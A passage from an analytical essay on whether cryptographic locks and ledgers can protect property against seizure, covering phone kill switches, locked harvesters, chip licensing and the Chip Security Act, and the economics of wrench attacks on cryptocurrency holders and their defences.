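The ownership record can still cost a usurper money. Suppose an official seizes Ana's $300,000 house and tries to sell it. If buyers can see her title in the record and think there is a 20 per cent chance that a later government will return the house to her without compensating them, they should pay no more than $240,000, so the record costs the official at least $60,000. Lenders would be cautious too. *Secure property titles and development* (2005), a post on Szabo's blog, discusses economists who stress that people need reliable titles to use land as collateral. One of them, Craig Richardson, blames the collapse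 of Zimbabwe's economy on the loss of property rights and finds that drought made little difference.

Ana gets none of that $60,000 unless she gets the house back, and buyers demand the discount only because they think the people in power may change. If the official's side has police who never refuse an order, buyers might put her chance of recovering the house at 1 per cent, and the discount would fall to $3,000. An official who wants the land for a data centre and never plans to sell it wouldn't lose even the $3,000.

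## Cryptographic locks on machines, robots and computer chips

If the official had taken Ana's tractor instead of her house, she might have been able to stop it from working. An engineer can build a tractor that starts only when its owner authorizes it with a private key, so it won't run for anyone who takes it without the key. Some people think most physical property will eventually work this way.

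### Srinivasan's case

Srinivasan's 2025 essay *All Property Becomes Cryptography* starts with bitcoin, because people of every political faction agree on who has how much of it. Now that stablecoins are legal, he expects shares, bonds and every other financial asset to move onto ledgers too. He then turns to physical things, with the example of a man who opens his front door by proving that he holds a particular token on Ethereum. He argues that the same lock would suit a car, a plane or an office building. A digital signature can also start an engine, so he extends the idea to cranes, drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots. He excludes the food on your plate and the shirt on your back, which he considers a negligible share of the world's value, and predicts that people will use ledgers to secure more than 99 per cent of that value.

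In The Cognitive Revolution's December 2023 interview *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan asks people who fear AI to name the "actuator", meaning whatever would physically hurt them. He thinks it would have to be another person or a machine such as a drone. By the time there are enough drones and robots for this to matter, he expects people to have cryptographic control over them, so that nobody could command one without its private key. He adds that this depends on the controller inside the machine being free of mistakes, and suggests using AI to attack it during testing.

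The proposal is attractive because a single token could replace both a car's registration papers and its ignition key, which now belong to separate systems. If Ana sold her car, the transaction that recorded the sale would also give the buyer the ability to drive it (whether a court would treat the buyer as the owner depends on the law on tokens). Some worry that ordinary people can't look after keys. Srinivasan answers that cryptocurrency wallets gave them a financial reason to keep a key secret and close at hand, and he estimates that hundreds of millions of people now do so.

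His claim that a blockchain is the only truly secure system is less convincing. He contrasts large public blockchains with the Pentagon, which hackers repeatedly break into. But the tractor's lock is a small computer attached to an engine, and whoever has the tractor can take that computer apart. The blockchain's security doesn't protect the lock, just as it didn't protect the seeds that Coldcards generated.

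### How a machine checks a command

Suppose the controller in Ana's tractor, the computer that runs the engine, stores her public key. When she presses "start" on her phone, the controller sends the phone a random number. The phone signs a message containing the command, the tractor's serial number and the random number, and the controller checks the signature much as a Bitcoin node would. A thief who recorded yesterday's message can't reuse it, because today's random number is different.

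He could instead try to load new software that skips the check. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the controller powers up, a short program that the factory wrote permanently into the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. If a signature doesn't match, the start-up stops. The signatures are usually the manufacturer's, so Ana depends on the manufacturer's key as well as her own.

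If the tractor is supposed to obey whoever holds its token, the controller also has to check the ledger to identify the holder. A thief can block the controller's aerial so that it can't reach the ledger and detect that the token has moved. A dishonest seller could do the same to keep driving a tractor he had sold.

Revocation, or cancelling somebody's permission to use the machine, has the same problem. Ana can send a command to lock the tractor, but a tractor that never receives it will keep running. She can avoid this by issuing permits that expire. If each permit lasts seven days and she renews it only when it runs out, a thief who steals the tractor at a random time can use it for three and a half days on average. With one-day permits he would get only half a day, but Ana would lose at least a day's work if the mobile network failed for two days during the harvest.

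### What a thief still gains

Even a perfect lock only prevents unauthorised use. It can't stop a thief from loading Ana's tractor onto a lorry and taking it abroad. She then can't plough her field with it, even if it still works only with her key. The lock protects her indirectly, by making the tractor less worth stealing.

Let V be what the working machine is worth to the taker, either to use or to sell. Let C be the cost of the cheapest way to remove the lock, S what he could get for the parts, and K the cost of taking the machine, including the risk of punishment. He will either remove the lock or sell the parts, whichever pays more, so his gain is

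G = max(V − C, S) − K

Suppose the parts are worth $60,000 and K, the cost to him of taking the tractor, is $10,000. Without a lock, he gains $290,000. If the lock costs $50,000 to remove, he gains $240,000. If nobody can remove it, he can still gain $50,000 by selling the parts, so he takes the tractor. An unbreakable lock would deter him only if K were above $60,000, and K is high mainly where police and courts do their jobs.

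The cheapest way to remove a lock often doesn't involve cryptography. A burglar can force open a door that has a cryptographic lock with a crowbar, and the house remains just as livable. If a new controller for the tractor costs $5,000 to buy and fit, C is at most $5,000. C is high only when the maker builds the lock into the part that accounts for most of the machine's value, such as the processor in an expensive computer.

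C also depends on how many machines the taker wants to unlock, because a flaw in one controller usually exists in every tractor of the same model. If finding such a flaw costs $2 million, a gang with ten stolen tractors would spend $200,000 per tractor, while a government with 10,000 would spend $200. The lock therefore protects Ana least against the most powerful taker. AI agents that find flaws cheaply, as they already do in smart contracts, would reduce the cost for both.

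### What happened to phone theft

Phones provide the best evidence on whether locks deter thieves. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up an erased iPhone without the owner's password. MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) reported early falls in iPhone robberies of 38 per cent in San Francisco, 24 per cent in London and 19 per cent in New York. After twelve months, iPhone thefts were down 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, and smartphone theft in London had halved, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015).

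These figures call for caution because the officials who announced them were campaigning for laws that would make such locks compulsory, and because phone theft might have been falling anyway. Thefts of all smartphones fell 27 per cent in San Francisco and 16 per cent in New York, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Cellphone 'kill switch' leads to sharp declines in theft*. iPhone thefts fell further in both cities, so the lock probably made some difference. Consumer Reports (2015) also found a national decline, but a change in its survey method could account for part of it.

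Some thieves may have switched to other phones, but that explains little of the fall in iPhone thefts. Thefts of Samsung devices rose, and New York's attorney general told reporters that criminals had learned to choose phones without a kill switch (WBUR, *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft*, 2014). Fortune's *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* (2014) puts the Samsung rise in San Francisco at 12 per cent and points out that thieves there took far more iPhones. If they had been taking 700 iPhones and 100 Samsungs, for example, the changes would come to 266 fewer iPhones and 12 more Samsungs.

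9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* reports that, according to police data, iPhone thefts fell by only 11 per cent in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, and 17 per cent in Austin, and rose by 32 per cent in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney suggested that thieves still took the chance because the lock wasn't on by default in older iPhones and people would buy locked ones for parts.

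A decade later, thieves were again profiting from stolen phones. Police figures in The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts* add up to 67,146 phone thefts and robberies in London in 2023 and 81,374 in 2024, a rise of 21 per cent. The head of London's Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, said that about 80 per cent of the stolen devices were being reactivated abroad, and blamed security flaws. Phone companies also share a blacklist of stolen handsets, but iDNES.cz's *Vstávají brzy, aby před školou stihli ukrást mobil* explains that many foreign networks ignore it. The article also reports that one gang offered children £380 for stealing an iPhone 16 Max, £220 for an iPhone 15 and £20 for an iPhone 12.

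In 2026 Apple strengthened the lock, and Rowley said that the share of stolen phones coming back into use had dropped to 20 per cent or less (LBC's *'You need to give up'*). Such a drop could greatly reduce what a dealer can pay a thief. Suppose a reactivated phone sells for £600 and a locked one yields £100 in parts. When 80 per cent of phones can be reactivated, the average stolen phone is worth £500 to the dealer. At 20 per cent it is worth £200, so he can no longer pay a thief £380 without losing money.

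London recorded 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, down 19 per cent from 49,136 a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*. But thefts had already fallen by about 12 per cent in 2025, before Apple's update. The police were also putting more effort into catching thieves, and Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports more than 700 arrests in a month, in the force's largest crackdown on phone theft. Those arrests came in September, too late to affect these figures, but earlier operations may have contributed to the fall.

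The lock probably reduces theft, as long as the manufacturer keeps repairing it and thieves can't sell the phones where the repairs don't matter. It does much less for people whose phones have already been stolen. The Independent reports that thieves stole 587,498 phones in London between 2017 and February 2024, of which 13,998, or 2.4 per cent, were recovered.

Phone thieves want money, so a lower resale price discourages them. But a government that confiscates protesters' phones to stop them from organising gets what it wants even if every phone stays locked. Similarly, a rival who wants to drive Ana off her land gains from taking her tractor even if he can't start it.

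### Harvesters and warheads

In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. Some of it went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. A businessman who knew the dealership told reporters that the combine harvesters wouldn't start when they arrived because someone had locked them remotely. He said the people who had them were looking for help to bypass the lock, but could still make some money by selling the machines for parts.

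The dealership lost its machines anyway. The soldiers had nothing to fear from the local police, so K was close to zero and the parts alone made the theft worthwhile. The lock reduced what they gained, at least for a while, partly because they couldn't reach the people who could unlock the harvesters. If the company's engineers had been in Melitopol, the soldiers could have ordered them to help.

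Since the 1960s, nuclear weapons have had permissive action links, which are coded devices inside a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States introduced them partly because it kept many of its warheads in allied countries. The soldiers who guard a weapon have to receive the code from a higher authority. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and designers placed the lock deep inside so that a thief couldn't simply cut it out.

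There is no public record of a thief trying to defeat one of these links. The closest historical parallel may be Ukraine, which had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, while Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had capable missile engineers, and experts disagree about how long they would have needed to take control of the weapons. Ukraine gave up the last of the warheads in 1996. The codes weren't the only reason, because it also received money and security assurances.

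The lock on a lost warhead needs to hold only until the state's soldiers arrive to recover it, but Ana's tractor lock would have to hold for years because, in the situation she worries about, nobody would come to recover the tractor.

### Locking computing power

AI chips are better suited to a cryptographic lock than tractors are. The lock can be built into the same silicon that does the computing, so a thief can't cheaply replace the lock and keep the rest. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Computing power also gives people influence they can use in many ways, so those who lose it lose some of their say over the future.

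One approach relies on trusted hardware, an area of a chip built to keep keys and programs secret even from the machine's operator. Suppose Ana rents a computer in Ben's data centre and doesn't want him to see her data. The chip's maker gave it a private key at the factory and signed a certificate for the matching public key. Ana sends the chip a random number. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and creates a new pair of keys for this session. It then uses its factory key to sign a message containing the hash, the random number and the new public key. Ana checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program she expects. If both are right, she encrypts her data with the new public key and sends it.

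This procedure, called remote attestation, gives Ana evidence about which program is running on a machine she has never seen. But Ben can still unplug the machine.

Trusted hardware is also seriously vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025 several groups of researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from widely used versions of the hardware and produce false attestations. The main manufacturers replied that they hadn't designed these products to withstand such attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about remote hackers, but the hardware is little help to an owner whose data centre has been taken over, because the new occupants have physical access to the servers.

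Researchers in AI governance have proposed a different kind of lock, mainly to enforce export controls. Each chip would need a licence, a signed message that lets that chip perform a set number of operations. The chip would count its operations and stop or slow down at the limit until it received a new licence with a valid signature. A limit on operations is harder to cheat than an expiry date, because the operator could give the chip a false time. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because someone could bring the new licence on a memory stick.

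Suppose Ana and some partners own 1,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, and each licence covers 30 days of continuous work. If someone seizes the chips at a random moment, the current licences have 15 days left on average. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 15 days' use of all the chips is worth $720,000, or 2.4 per cent of their $30 million value. To keep using the chips after that, the taker has to break the lock or get a new signature. This estimate assumes that the taker can't reset the counter or replace the software that reads it, which the physical attacks on trusted hardware give reason to doubt.

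### What American law may require

The United States Congress has been considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and is meant to detect advanced AI chips that smugglers have diverted to China. The bill's main requirement is location verification, according to a summary from a House committee that supports it, carried in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips.

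The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 is looser than that. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules if they harmed American competitiveness. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, but periodic on-site audits would count as one, according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be random, which would let a company hide evidence before the inspectors arrive.

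The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that might go into the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

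The toughest option in the bill is a location signal. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that someone has taken over the building it has always been in, and it wouldn't stop the chip from working for the new occupants. The bill is meant to help a government control exports, and it gives chip owners no new power over their chips.

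### Who holds the master keys

Most machine locks have more than one key. Ana's key starts the tractor, but the manufacturer's key approves the software that controls which key starts it. If the manufacturer signs an update that replaces Ana's key with someone else's, the tractor will accept it. A company that delivers updates for the manufacturer may have the same power, and a government can give orders to either of them. Apple can remove Activation Lock for a customer who shows proof of purchase. This helps people who have forgotten their passwords, but it also means Apple can bypass the lock.

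Ana is in a similar position to holders of USDT, whose issuer can freeze their tokens. The system that disabled the stolen harvesters in Chechnya could also disable the harvester of a farmer who had fallen out with the company or its government. Szabo's car lender loses access after the last payment, but a manufacturer normally keeps it as long as the machine needs updates.

Ana could buy a tractor that accepts no updates, but then nobody could fix a flaw in its lock. London's phone thefts show how much a lock can depend on such fixes. A better compromise is to require both her and the manufacturer to sign every update, so that neither can change the software alone. She would still need someone she trusts to tell her what each update does. She would also have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't hidden another key in the chip, which she has no practical way to check.

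Srinivasan's prediction that people will have cryptographic control over drones and robots leaves open which people. If a government's police robots obey only signed commands and the government has the key, the lock makes its control more secure. Owners would benefit only if the keys were divided. For example, a robot might carry out an eviction only with signatures from five of nine judges in different regions. Any five judges could then stop the eviction by refusing to sign, which would restore some of the protection that human police gave owners. A permissive action link works similarly, since the people who have the weapon need someone else's approval to use it.

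But five judges are much easier to bribe, threaten or replace than the thousands of officers that mass evictions used to require. The government could also order a new batch of robots without the lock. Divided keys would help owners only if somebody outside the government could inspect the robots and the factories that make them, and act on what they found.

### What nobody can lock

Land, oil and copper have no controller that could check a signature. A landowner can put a cryptographic lock on a gate, but anyone who gets past it can still grow wheat in the field. Oil burns and copper conducts electricity whoever owns them. An engineer could lock a solar farm's electronics, but the panels produce current whenever the sun shines, so someone who seized the farm would only have to replace the locked parts.

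These things make up much more of the world's wealth than Srinivasan allows. He gives no calculation for his figure of 99 per cent, and his only exceptions are food and clothing. Schuster estimates the value of the UK's land register alone at trillions of pounds. Recording land titles on a ledger, as Srinivasan might suggest in reply, wouldn't physically keep anyone off the land.

Locked machines also depend on things that nobody can lock. If an official seizes Ana's robots, he can't run them without her key. If he instead seizes the power station and the land under her factory, she can't run the robots either, even with the key. They might then strike a deal, but the official can probably wait longer, because he can use the power and land without her robots.

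How much Ana could get in such a deal depends on what else the official could do. Suppose he has taken her $300,000 tractor, nobody can break the lock, and the parts are worth $60,000. If he can't get another tractor, unlocking this one would gain him $240,000 over selling the parts, so he might pay her up to that much. Now suppose he has a robot factory that can build a new tractor for $100,000. He can sell the old one's parts and build a new one for a net cost of $40,000, so he won't pay Ana more than that. If the cost of building a tractor falls to $60,000, her key is worth nothing to him.

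Locks on the most advanced chips should stay useful longer than locks on tractors, because someone who seizes the chips can't quickly build the factories needed to replace them. While those factories are scarce, a group that could lock its chips securely would have bargaining power, even against a much stronger opponent. As robots get better at building factories, that opponent will offer less for a key. The opponent may not have to offer anything if it can find the people who hold the key and force them to use it.

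## Forcing the person who holds the key

An official who has seized Ana's robots but can't start them may arrest Ana. A burglar who hears that she owns bitcoin may find it easier to threaten her than to attack her wallet. People call this a wrench attack, after a cartoon in the webcomic xkcd about getting past strong encryption by hitting the owner with a five-dollar wrench. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using or threatening force to take somebody's cryptocurrency, and notes that no security measure can guarantee that a victim held at gunpoint will keep their money.

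### What an attacker expects to gain

Let R be the value Ana could hand over while an attacker has her, p the chance that he gets it, and H his cost of finding and holding her, including his accomplices' pay and the risk of prison. His expected gain is

pR − H

If Ana has $500,000 in bitcoin behind one key (R), p is 50 per cent and H is $50,000, the attacker gains $200,000 on average. The attack stops paying when R falls below $100,000.

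H can be low for the person who plans the attack. In December 2025 three masked men broke into a house in Solihull, England, beat the owner with hammers and threatened his pregnant wife. According to Newsbeast's *«Θα σκοτώσουμε το μωρό σου»*, which retells a BBC interview, they didn't know how to get at his cryptocurrency and took instructions from a man on a video call. After 45 minutes they had hundreds of thousands of pounds. The man on the call told them to take 10,000 each and kept the rest.

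CertiK (2026), a blockchain security firm, describes an increasingly common division of labour in which organisers buy data on victims and launder the money, while young men they recruit through messaging apps carry out the violence for a fixed fee. French authorities recorded 90 cases and made 223 arrests between January and mid-August 2026, according to *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026). Such arrests make attacks riskier or more expensive for the organisers only if the organisers themselves are among those arrested or recruits demand more money as a result.

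Leaked records make victims easier to find. A French tax official allegedly stole and sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency holders in 2024, including their addresses, phone numbers and holdings. In January 2026 Waltio, a tax-reporting company, disclosed a breach that affected about 50,000 users. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, told Comben that a data breach was "very likely" behind the French surge. CertiK also thinks leaks matter, but its data doesn't show how often attackers use information from insiders.

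Attackers can also confront a victim at home or take them somewhere more secluded. Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, considers kidnapping much harder than a home invasion because it takes more planning and exposes the attackers for longer. Some attackers target the owner's relatives or acquaintances instead, as happened in 25 to 30 per cent of attacks by early 2026 and in more than 40 per cent of those in France.

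### How many attacks, and how many succeed

CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 attacks and $40.9 million in losses in 2025, up from 41 attacks and $28.3 million the year before. For the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 52 attacks and $124.1 million. Chainalysis counted 46 incidents up to late June, 12 of which led to a payment, and put the amount stolen at just over $30 million, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

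The money totals differ so much because they measure different things. CertiK's $124.1 million is "recorded exposure", which includes unpaid ransoms and money that authorities later froze or recovered. Chainalysis's $30 million covers only successful thefts. When Chainalysis adds attempts, its total rises to $107 million, fairly close to CertiK's.

CertiK's finding that recorded losses rose almost twelvefold in a year is doubtful. CertiK counted $10.5 million in losses from 39 attacks in the first half of 2025. But in January 2025 the kidnappers of David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, demanded €10 million for him alone, so that total probably leaves out many unpaid demands. Chainalysis counted $180 million in thefts and attempts in all of 2025 and $107 million in half of 2026, a much smaller increase.

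The incident counts are closer, but the firms classify the incidents differently. CertiK lists 20 home invasions and 16 kidnappings, while Chainalysis finds kidnapping more common. Chainalysis says about six of its kidnappings would count as home invasions under other trackers' rules, which would make home invasions more common in its data too.

Both firms miss many attacks. CertiK found 33 in France in the first half of 2026 and Chainalysis found 30, but the French interior minister put the number at 77. CertiK includes only public cases that it can verify. The minister said the figure was 45 a year earlier, although his ministry told Comben that it started recording these cases on 1 January 2026 and has no figures for 2025. The people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed described eleven attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police. Some feared that reporting would expose them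 again as cryptocurrency owners, and others doubted that the police would help.

Missing reports also make p hard to estimate. Victims who pay quietly aren't counted, which makes the success rate look too low, while attacks abandoned early may go unreported, which makes it look too high. Chainalysis finds that 67 per cent of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. It attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, so the fall isn't evidence that owners have become better at protecting themselves. In 105 attacks that newspapers reported between 2014 and 2023, Ordekian and colleagues found 70 successes, 29 failures and six unknown outcomes, which means about 71 per cent of the known outcomes were successes. Even at a 26 per cent success rate, the attack on Ana would earn $80,000 on average.

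A few large thefts can make up most of the totals. In March 2026 attackers forced a holder in Britain known as Sillytuna to give up about $24 million. If Chainalysis's $30 million includes this theft, the other eleven payments averaged about $550,000.

Violence still accounts for a small part of cryptocurrency theft. Chainalysis attributes $58 million to violent theft in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the year's total. The hack of the exchange Bybit that February took $1.4 billion, roughly 40 per cent of the total, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). But Ordekian and colleagues found no relationship between people's security knowledge and their chance of becoming victims.

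### Putting the money out of reach

Ana can lower R by keeping only $20,000 in an ordinary wallet and requiring a second person's signature to move the rest of her savings. An attacker who can't reach the other signer can then get at most $20,000, so at the same p and H he loses $40,000 on average.

If the other signer is Ana's sister, though, the attacker can hurt Ana while her sister listens on the phone. In April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT. CertiK reports that his family paid 3 million, of which the authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million. A company in another country that signs only after checking on Ana in person would be harder to pressure, but Ana would be hiring it to refuse while someone hurts her.

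A withdrawal delay raises H, because the attacker has to hold Ana until it ends. Bitcoin users can build one with a vault, which first sends a withdrawn coin to a temporary script. After 1,008 blocks, or about a week, Ana's everyday key can spend the coin. Until then, a cancel key can send it to a backup address whose keys are in several countries. Ana's wallet signs the payments to the temporary script and the backup address in advance, then deletes the signing key so nobody can redirect them. The cancel key only releases the payment to the backup address.

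Someone Ana trusts keeps the cancel key, watches the ledger and uses the key if an unexpected withdrawal starts. A thief who steals the cancel key can't take the coin, but he could block every withdrawal Ana tries to make. The owners of the backup keys also have to be hard to reach, or the attacker will go after them instead.

Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which victims made a transfer under threat and then stopped it, because their exchanges waited 24 hours before completing it. An exchange without such a wait offers much less protection. According to CryptoPotato's *30 Minutes, 5 Masked Men and $2 Million in Crypto*, the investor Evan Luthra says five masked men in Oxford used his face to unlock his phone and emptied his exchange accounts of more than $2 million in half an hour. A delay of a few hours may also be too short. The same article describes two armed brothers who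 allegedly held a Minnesota family for nine hours to get $8 million.

Suppose the police have a 20 per cent chance of finding Ana on each day of a kidnapping. The kidnappers have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding discovery during a one-day delay, but only a 21 per cent chance during a week-long one. Balland's rescue took 48 hours and involved 230 members of an elite police unit. If nobody is looking for Ana, a week-long delay keeps her captive for the week and costs the kidnappers little more than her food.

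Keeping a low profile makes Ana harder to find, and eight of the ten people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended it. But exchanges have to check their customers' identities, and one interviewee called the resulting lists of names and addresses a "shopping list" for criminals. Once someone has stolen such a list, Ana can't remove her name from it.

### When the attacker doesn't believe her

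Splitting the keys deters an attack on Ana only if the attacker knows beforehand that she can't pay. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain by giving up the power to comply with a threat, as long as whoever might threaten them finds out in time. A shop does this by posting a sign that its staff can't open the safe. An attacker who learns about Ana's second signer only after breaking into her house has already incurred most of H, and he may think she is lying.

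He then has to decide whether to go on. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ana has another key that would release $500,000, and a 50 per cent chance that another hour of violence would make her reveal it. That hour is worth $25,000 to him. If he values the added risk at $5,000, he will continue whether or not the other key exists, so Ana would be better off having one to give him.

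Decoy wallets are supposed to solve this problem. Ana puts a believable amount in a separate wallet and hands it over, hoping the attacker will leave. The 2025 CertiK report recommends this, but it also describes a case that shows the danger. In October 2025 a group lured the entrepreneur Roman Novak and his wife Anna to a meeting in the United Arab Emirates and tortured them for the keys to a supposed $500 million. When the kidnappers found much less than that in the wallets, they killed the couple.

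A decoy wallet works better against a thief who picked Ana at random than against one who has read her tax return. Decoys also become less convincing as more people use them, because a thief who finds $20,000 will then expect a second wallet. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could produce a false proof that its owner has no money. But attackers would soon hear about that feature and stop trusting the proofs, even from owners who really had no money.

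Secrecy makes it harder to warn attackers off. If Ana advertises her week-long delay, she also tells criminals that she has something worth protecting. A well-known company can advertise its delay because everyone already knows it has money. Delays would protect private owners better if they were so common that attackers expected them everywhere, but judging by today's figures, attackers evidently don't expect them.

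### When the state wants the key

Officials can commit wrench attacks too. Five of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected involved corrupt police in India, Ukraine and Nigeria, who took victims to police stations and extorted cryptocurrency from them with false accusations.

A government acting openly has a much lower H than a gang. It can hold Ana without hiding her, and nobody will arrest its officers for it. It may also know what she owns. In January 2026 the European Union began applying DAC8, a rule that requires cryptocurrency businesses to report their customers' transactions and tax authorities to share the reports automatically. A week's delay won't deter a government that can imprison Ana for years. If her savings are in a stablecoin, it can ask the issuer to freeze them instead of detaining her.

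Courts can punish people for keeping a key secret. In Britain the police can order someone to decrypt data or disclose a key, and refusal usually carries up to two years in prison. American courts disagree about when the right not to incriminate oneself covers a password. Francis Rawls, a former police officer suspected of possessing child abuse images, spent more than four years in jail for contempt of court because he didn't unlock two hard drives. He said he had forgotten the passwords. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that such detention could last no longer than 18 months.

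A judge may also disbelieve someone who says he can't comply. The American lawyer H. Beatty Chadwick spent 14 years in jail because he didn't hand over $2.5 million in a divorce case. He said he had lost it in bad investments. In 2009 another judge released him because he concluded that jail would never make Chadwick pay.

A limited punishment won't make someone hand over money they value more than avoiding the punishment. If Ana would give up $200,000 to avoid each year in prison, the threat of two years isn't enough to make her hand over $500,000. In 2021 German prosecutors said they had seized a wallet with more than 1,700 bitcoin but couldn't open it. Its owner had served his sentence for secretly mining coins on other people's computers and never told prosecutors the password. A government without limits on punishment could have kept him in prison or tortured him.

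The usual precedent for taking assets from a whole population is the American gold order of April 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt gave people until 1 May to hand in their gold coin and bullion for $20.67 an ounce. Each person could keep $100 worth, and there were a few other exemptions. Anyone who refused risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison. In January 1934 the government raised the price to $35, so people who had obeyed missed a gain of 69 per cent. Officials didn't search every house, and some gold never came in. Gold in banks was much easier to control. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had more than 5,000 ounces at Chase National Bank, and the bank refused to return it.

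The large bitcoin seizures of recent years mostly came from searches and bargaining.

| Case | Bitcoin | How the government got control |
|---|---|---|
| James Zhong, United States, 2021 | About 50,700 | Agents found devices in a floor safe and a popcorn tin |
| Bitfinex hack, United States, 2022 | About 94,600 | Agents decrypted a file of keys in a suspect's cloud storage |
| Movie2k, Germany, 2024 | Nearly 50,000 | A suspect transferred the coins to the police |
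| Prince Group, United States, 2025 | 127,271 | The government didn't say |

Researchers traced the Prince Group coins to a mining pool whose wallets, like the faulty Coldcards, generated predictable keys. Somebody moved the coins out of those wallets in December 2020, nearly five years before the American government announced that it had them. It is unknown whether a government agency guessed the keys. In the other three cases the owner had left a key where investigators could find it or had decided to cooperate. These cases make governments look more successful than they are, because officials have less reason to announce a failure like the one in Germany in 2021.

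### What automated policing does to the cost

Finding, guarding and questioning people takes a lot of staff, some of whom may refuse to hurt a prisoner. AI systems could match leaked customer lists against the public ledger and then track every likely owner by camera. Robots could guard the prisoners. Suppose this cuts H from $40,000 to $1,000 per owner. With p at 50 per cent, the smallest holding worth pursuing falls from $80,000 to $2,000.

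AI could also save criminals money. The 2025 CertiK report predicts that they will fake video calls from a supposedly kidnapped child or spouse to demand a ransom without holding anybody. The report gives no count of such cases.

Flight is one of the best defences a key holder has. Ana can memorise her seed phrase and take her wealth across a border without carrying anything, while the owner of a farm would have to leave it behind. But she has to leave before the government arrests her, and automated border checks could make that difficult. Relatives who stay behind can become hostages. She also needs a country that will let her in, refuse to send her back and protect her from anyone who pursues her.

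Dispersed custodians can help if Ana can't leave. She might set up a 3-of-5 scheme with all five signers abroad, in countries that don't cooperate with her government, and tell them to ignore any request she makes from prison. Her government then can't take the coin by threatening her. But Ana can't spend it from prison either, so on Barzel's test her ownership is worth very little to her then. The scheme is more useful to a political movement or a family, because other members can still spend the money if one of them goes to prison. A government that only wants to keep Ana from funding its opponents can do so by locking her up.

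A custodian abroad also protects less against an order with a deadline than against a surprise attack. If a new law gives Ana two months to surrender her coin, she has time to wait out the delay and ask each signer to sign. The government can punish her for not surrendering the coin even if she no longer can.

### Can a government coerce everyone?

Defenders of cryptographic ownership can accept that any one person will give in to enough force, but they reply that force is hard to use on many people. A government can freeze a hundred thousand bank accounts with a few orders, but to take bitcoin from a hundred thousand people it has to find and pressure each of them separately.

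This argument is right about the cost of forcing owners to give up their keys one at a time. At $40,000 each, pressuring 100,000 owners would cost $4 billion, and if each had $20,000 in bitcoin, the government could collect at most $2 billion. But a government doesn't have to pressure everyone if most people obey its threats, as the gold order shows.

Suppose the government threatens those 100,000 owners with prison but can find and imprison only 2,000 of them, and each owner would pay $150,000 to avoid the prison term. If everyone refuses, each owner has a 2 per cent chance of prison, an expected loss of $3,000, so refusing is better than giving up $20,000. If only 5,000 refuse, the chance rises to 40 per cent and the expected loss to $60,000, so obeying is better. Refusing is the better choice only when more than 15,000 owners do it. Owners can therefore protect one another by refusing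 together, but each has to trust that enough others will refuse. The government can weaken that trust by publicly arresting the first few who refuse.

Now suppose automated policing lets the government find and imprison 20,000 people. Even if all 100,000 owners refuse, each has a 20 per cent chance of prison and an expected loss of $30,000, which is more than the coin is worth. Everyone who can hand over the coin has a reason to, and the government may not have to imprison many people.

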